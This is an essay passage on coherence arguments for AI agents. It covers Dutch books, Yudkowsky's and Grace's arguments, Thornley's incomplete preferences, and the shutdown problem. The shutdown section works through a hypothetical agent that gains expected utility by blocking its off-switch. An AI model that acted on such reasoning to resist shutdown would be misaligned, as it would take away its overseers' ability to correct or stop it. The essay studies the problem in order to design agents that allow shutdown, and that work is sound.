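Before the test, the copies' average probability of a positive result is 0.5, and their average probability of both a positive result and a fault is (0.72 + 0.02)/2 = 0.37. The system should therefore pay 0.37/0.5 = 0.74 for a ticket that pays 1 if there is a fault and is refunded if the test is negative. But after a positive result, the copies' probabilities of a fault are 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.50.

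An opponent sells the system the ticket for 0.74 and buys it back for 0.50 if the test is positive, gaining 0.24. The opponent also bets 0.12 at even odds that the test will be negative. The system loses 0.12 whatever the result, even though each copy obeys the probability axioms and Bayes' rule.

The solution is to give more weight to the copy that predicted the evidence better. After a positive result, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, as required. Preferences have a similar problem, since three copies that each have transitive preferences can produce a Condorcet cycle if they vote.

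One shared store of beliefs and utilities would make the whole agent coherent only if every decision used it. A language model that can send an email directly could bypass the store.

### Whether capable agents must become coherent

Some researchers expect advanced AI to become coherent whatever its original design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, makes the case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines a hospital administrator whose only goal is to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If the administrator spends $1,000,000 on a transplant that saves one life but refuses $10,000 for hygiene training that would save 100, he could save more lives by moving the money. If no such change would save more lives, he must be acting as if he puts a consistent price on a life, apart from complications with options too large for the budget.

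This argument concerns only behaviour, not internal design. The administrator might accept every option below $500,000 per life and reject every option above $600,000 without thinking of a price. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He suggests that a powerful AI may still look coherent to people who can't find its mistakes.

An agent with an incentive to become coherent won't necessarily do so. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) says that to reform itself, an agent must be able to detect the conflict in its preferences, expect a large enough loss to care, want to avoid that loss and be able to change its preferences. Without knowing how often these conditions hold, we can't tell how strong the pressure toward coherence is.

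Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has objected that coherence is compatible with any behaviour. A machine that twitches on the floor maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that an observer who invents such a function doesn't remove any conflicts inside the machine. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second probably will once the couple agrees.

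Grace thinks the pressure toward coherence could come from the agent itself, its makers or competition with more coherent agents. But she notes that humans are still incoherent after evolving for a very long time, so the pressure may be weak. Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models behave more consistently, which fits her view. A simpler explanation could be that more accurate answers conflict less.

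### Preferences with gaps

According to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing strategies worse than others available to them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that preferences are complete. Dutch book theorems constrain probabilities, not preferences. The complete class theorem does connect expected utility with avoiding such strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

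Thornley defends incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent has no preference between protecting a wetland and restoring a cathedral. If it is indifferent, adding $100 to the wetland budget should make it choose the wetland. If it still has no preference, there is a gap in its preferences. A single score can't represent that gap, because if both options score 5 and the extra $100 raises the wetland's score to 5.1, the agent must prefer the wetland.

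Two scores can represent a gap in the agent's preferences if it prefers one option to another only when both scores are higher. Suppose the wetland scores (3, 1), the cathedral (1, 3) and the improved wetland (3.1, 1.1). The agent prefers the improved wetland to the original but has no preference between either version and the cathedral. These preferences are transitive for any network weights, because if X scores higher than Y on both and Y scores higher than Z on both, X scores higher than Z on both.

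Yudkowsky replies that an opponent can exploit the gaps in the agent's preferences. The agent is willing to trade the improved wetland for the cathedral, and the cathedral for the original wetland, so two trades can leave it with something worse than it started with. Thornley answers with a rule that the agent should never choose something worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading away the improved wetland, the agent would therefore keep the cathedral rather than accept the original wetland. The rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee its later choices.

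Critics object that the rule gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. After the first swap, the agent behaves as if it preferred the cathedral to the original wetland. They argue that if many different offers might arise by chance, the agent would have to settle its preferences in advance to avoid a poor overall strategy. Thornley replies that agents with complete preferences can also end up with a worse outcome through bad luck.

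The rule seems to prevent the simple money pump, but it depends on memory. If one copy of the agent makes the first swap and another copy, unaware of it, makes the second, the agent still loses the improvement. A developer would have to guarantee both a design that permits gaps and a shared record of rejected options.

The dispute matters because incomplete preferences might make an agent easier to switch off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the "shutdown problem" as designing an agent that people can safely turn off and that pursues its goals effectively without trying to prevent or cause its own shutdown.

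Standard coherence can work against the second requirement. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a result by Thornley whose assumptions include transitivity, a weakened independence axiom and planning backwards from later choices. Under these assumptions, the agent acts on its preferences about what will happen, and many agents would favour preventing shutdown because they expect to achieve more by continuing. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 4 if someone switches it off, with equal chances of each. If blocking the switch guarantees that it keeps running but reduces its utility by 1, the agent expects 9 from blocking the switch and 7 from leaving it alone.

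A designer could build an agent that never prefers running to shutdown, or shutdown to running. Let s, between 0 and 1, measure how well a task goes, and let L be 1 if the agent keeps running and 0 if it is switched off. Give each outcome two scores, s + 2L and s − 2L, and have the agent prefer one outcome to another only when both of its scores are higher. The first score is always higher for running and the second is always higher for shutdown, so the agent prefers neither. When two outcomes have the same L, both scores are higher for the one with the higher s, so the agent still tries to do its task well.

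This gap holds for any weights that produce s, but something must determine L correctly. The gap also doesn't determine what the agent will do. An agent with no preference might arbitrarily choose to block the switch, so a further rule would have to make it leave the switch alone.

### Whether built-in coherence is safer

Built-in coherence makes an agent easier to predict and check. If a program chooses by expected utility, an auditor can read its probabilities and utilities, calculate what it will do in a situation that has never occurred, and explain its mistakes. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical system that fails to ask follow-up questions, which might be because it is too confident in its diagnosis or because it treats questions as a burden on the patient. A developer needs to know which, and the system's stated beliefs help only if it acts on them. However, the utilities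 may come from a network that nobody understands, so a guarantee that the agent maximises them doesn't show that they are the right ones.

Coherence can also make a wrong objective more dangerous. Grace argues that conflicting preferences waste effort, as when a company changes its chief executive and reverses its plans. An agent that works towards a harmful goal on six days out of ten and against it on the other four makes two days' progress, while a coherent agent makes ten. She concludes that greater coherence probably makes agents more goal-directed, and so moves them "at least weakly toward risk".

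Incoherence is a poor safeguard, though, because an inconsistent agent can still do serious harm in a single action, and attackers can exploit its inconsistencies. Developers also have commercial reasons to remove them. The case for building in coherent beliefs, and actions that follow from them, seems stronger than the case for one fixed ranking of every outcome. Coherent beliefs would also help an agent pursue a bad goal, but they don't give it a reason to resist being switched off, whereas a complete ranking that includes its own shutdown may.
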